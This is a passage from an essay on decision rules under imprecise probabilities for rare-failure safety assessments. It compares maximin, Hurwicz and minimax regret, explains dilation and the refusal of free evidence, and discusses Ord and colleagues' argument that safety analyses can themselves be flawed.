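| Replace | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Approval is cheapest if the failure probability is below 0.0032, the safeguard is cheapest between 0.0032 and 0.0038, and replacement is cheapest above 0.0038. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a preference objectively rational only if the preferred option is at least as good under every probability in the set. No option here passes that test against any other. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for such cases, including E-admissibility, which allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. That rule would allow all three options.

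An owner who wants a single answer needs a stricter rule. The three best-known ones disagree in this example:

- Maximin expected utility chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. With costs, this means the smallest worst-case cost, so the owner replaces the system.
- Hurwicz's rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives each option a score of w × (worst expected cost) + (1 − w) × (best expected cost) and chooses the lowest. With w = ½, the owner approves the system.
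- Minimax regret compares each option's cost with that of the cheapest option under the same probability. The difference is the regret, and the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The owner adds the safeguard.

### Maximin and implausible distributions

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give maximin a foundation like the one Savage gave expected utility. They start from an experiment Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. Many don't care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions. No single probability explains this, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in the other urn.

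Gilboa and Schmeidler keep most of the usual requirements for consistent preferences and add two conditions. The first, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much. For example, if an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, tossing a coin to decide which color to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the proportions are. The second condition is that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change which option is preferred. They prove that anyone who meets all these requirements chooses as if ranking options by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions.

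The main objection to maximin is that it can base the decision on the least plausible distribution in the set. In the example, the owner pays $35 million because the failure probability could be 0.006, even if only a very strange distribution would make it that high. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the probability was 0.006 and a 90% chance that it was zero would expect approval to cost $6 million.

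A defender can reply that the owner doesn't have to include every distribution that the facts allow. Gilboa and Schmeidler read their set of distributions in two ways. It can contain the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, in which case the rule is Wald's. It can also represent a person's beliefs, so it may leave out distributions that the person doesn't take seriously.

This reply helps if the owner has evidence against the worst distribution, such as records showing that the plates come from one manufacturing process. Without such evidence, the owner is again making a judgement about the tail, and the decision depends on which distributions the owner chooses to rule out.

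### Hurwicz's weight and regret

Critics of Hurwicz's rule object that no fact about the system determines the weight w. In the example, raising w from 0.5 to 0.55 changes the choice from approval to the safeguard, and raising it to 0.65 changes it to replacement. Each option's expected cost is linear in the failure probability and never falls as that probability rises, so the rule gives the same answer as assuming a failure probability of exactly 0.006w. With w = 0.5, the owner is acting on a failure probability of 0.003 that did not come from data.

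The best defence is probably that a regulator could fix w once and apply it to every system, much as it fixes ε. This would at least be consistent, and applicants would know in advance how much caution to expect. But for very rare failures U can be millions of times the true value, so U would determine the result unless its weight were tiny.

Under minimax regret, the choice between approval and the safeguard can also depend on a replacement that the owner won't buy. If the replacement weren't for sale, the largest regret would be $14 million for approval and $16 million for the safeguard, so the owner would approve the system. When the replacement is for sale, the owner adds the safeguard instead, so a supplier could change the decision just by offering the replacement.

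Supporters of the rule can answer that the alternatives matter to someone who has to justify the decision later, because approving a system that fails looks worse if a proven replacement was on the market. That may accurately describe how officials feel, but it's a weak reason to change the choice between two options whose costs and risks have stayed the same.

### Paying to avoid information

Bayesians also object that following maximin can mean refusing free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this never happens to someone who maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution. Such a person can use the information to choose the best act in each case, which gives an expected utility at least as high as choosing one act for all cases.

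Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, use two urns to show how this fails for sets of probabilities. Each urn holds ten marbles. Ten marbles are black and ten are white overall, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

1. Before learning which urn the coin selected, the gambler knows that the chance of black is exactly ½. The bet is worth 1 on average, so the gambler takes it.
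2. After learning which urn it is, the gambler knows only that the chance of black is between 0 and 1. The bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3, so a gambler who follows maximin refuses it and gets 0.
3. The gambler can foresee this refusal and will therefore pay anything up to 1 not to learn which urn it is.

Philosophers call this widening of the range "dilation". It follows from the usual way of learning with a set of probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes as updating each probability in the set separately.

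Dilation can also affect safety verdicts. Suppose a type of part fails in one use in 1,000 overall, and two factories each make half of the parts. A part chosen at random is safe at a threshold of 1.5 × 10⁻³. If the engineer then learns which factory made it, its failure probability could be anywhere from 0 to 2 × 10⁻³, so the verdict becomes undecided. The rule that extra facts never raise U still holds, because the engineer has switched from assessing parts of this type in general to assessing parts from one factory, which may be worse.

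Bradley and Steele agree that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, since anyone can ignore evidence that doesn't help. They propose a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability in the set. They prove that this rule never requires people to pay to avoid information, though it sometimes allows them to. According to earlier results they cite, no rule for sets of probabilities does better.

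A drawback of the permissive rule is that it allows all three options in the owner's table, so it avoids the objection partly by leaving the decision open. An organisation could instead commit in advance to a decision based on the overall rate, but it would then have to ignore the factory's name on a part that might fail twice as often as the average.

### When the argument may be wrong

All of these rules assume that the true failure probability lies between L and U. It may lie outside that range if the engineer made a mistake in the facts, the model or the arithmetic. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a risk assessment gives only the probability of a disaster assuming that its argument is sound.

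Let q be the chance that the argument is unsound, and let r be the largest failure probability in that case. Then

overall failure probability ≤ (1 − q)U + qr

If nothing limits r, it could be 1, and the bound becomes (1 − q)U + q. With U = 10⁻⁹ and q = 10⁻³, this is about 10⁻³, a million times the claimed figure. Ord and colleagues consider a milder case in which r is also 10⁻³, which makes the overall probability just over 10⁻⁶, still a thousand times the claimed figure. The second term, qr, adds no more than 10⁻⁹ only if r is at most 10⁻⁶.

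Lowering U further hardly helps once it is far below q. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If q is 10⁻³ and nothing limits r, reducing U from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴⁰ lowers the overall bound by only one part in a million.

A value of q much below one in a thousand would need a good argument of its own. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite studies showing that hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Neither figure transfers directly to safety assessments, which are usually checked more than drug charts are. But published work on rare failures contains similar mistakes, such as Ben-Haim's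 numbers for the pressure tube and the search that missed the gun's worst distribution.

To estimate q, Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds, with an example of each:

- In a calculation error, the mathematics or software is wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- In a model error, the theory is adequate but someone applies it badly. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
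- In a theory error, the background science is missing something. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps to heat it.

One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Before it opened, physicists calculated that the probability of it creating a form of matter able to consume the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural cosmic rays, but nobody would be around to observe an Earth that hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years.

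However, the same case suggests r can be very small. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, they calculated a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original limit. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, and most errors in a proof of safety don't make a disaster likely. Ord and colleagues accept that r is the hardest quantity to estimate. For the LHC, their main test case, they calculate that if q were 10⁻⁴, r would have to be below 0.15% to keep the expected number of deaths under 1,000. They thought nobody had justified such a low value. This is a fair criticism of the safety report they examined, but not evidence that r was higher.

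Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that an error could just as well mean the true risk is lower than claimed. This is correct for moderate probabilities, but when the claimed risk is one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and only negligibly lower. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that harmless. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. Their own argument could also be wrong, but even if there were a 90% chance that it was, the 10⁻⁹ in their example would still rise to about 10⁻⁷.

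### Doubt in each approach

A worst-case proof gives U = 0, so the overall limit is qr. Here q includes the chance that the stated set leaves out something that happens in use, such as an earthquake with more energy than the Kobe record. Making the set larger reduces q, but fewer designs will then pass.

For a probability estimate, q includes the chance that the assumed distribution is wrong in the tail. A margin of six standard deviations gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ if the distribution is normal. If it isn't normal but the mean and standard deviation are right, Chebyshev's inequality still limits the probability to 1/36, or 2.8%. An engineer who is 99% sure of the normal distribution can therefore claim a failure probability no lower than about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. Such a gap can occur in practice, as it did in the device that Harris and Soms described.

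Optimal bounds rely on fewer assumptions, which should make q smaller, but they fail if the true combination isn't in the admissible set. An extra fact can lower U, but it can also raise q. The engineer can weigh the two effects because the old bound still holds if only the new fact is wrong. For head-on shots at 2.289 km/s, the assumption that the plates' thickness has a single peak lowered the gun's bound from 37.9% to 16.3%. If there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, the overall bound is

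0.95 × 16.3% + 0.05 × 37.9% = 17.4%

The extra assumption is clearly worth making here. But when failures are rare, it may add very little, because even a small chance of falling back to the old bound can outweigh the new bound.

Ord and colleagues say that choosing pessimistic values within a model isn't enough, because the model may be wrong. They recommend checking whether the model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents, having other people repeat the calculations, and having a team of critics challenge the team that wrote the assessment. A second, independent argument is the most effective protection against a flaw in the first.

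They give the LHC's black-hole analysis as a good example. According to that analysis, any black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes without causing harm. If both arguments failed, black holes would either take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

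If two safety arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million if their flaws are independent. If a tenth of the flaws are common to both, the chance is about one in 10,000. A second team that repeats a calculation may catch an arithmetic mistake, but if both teams start from the same estimate of the strongest possible earthquake, an error in that estimate will make both arguments unsound.
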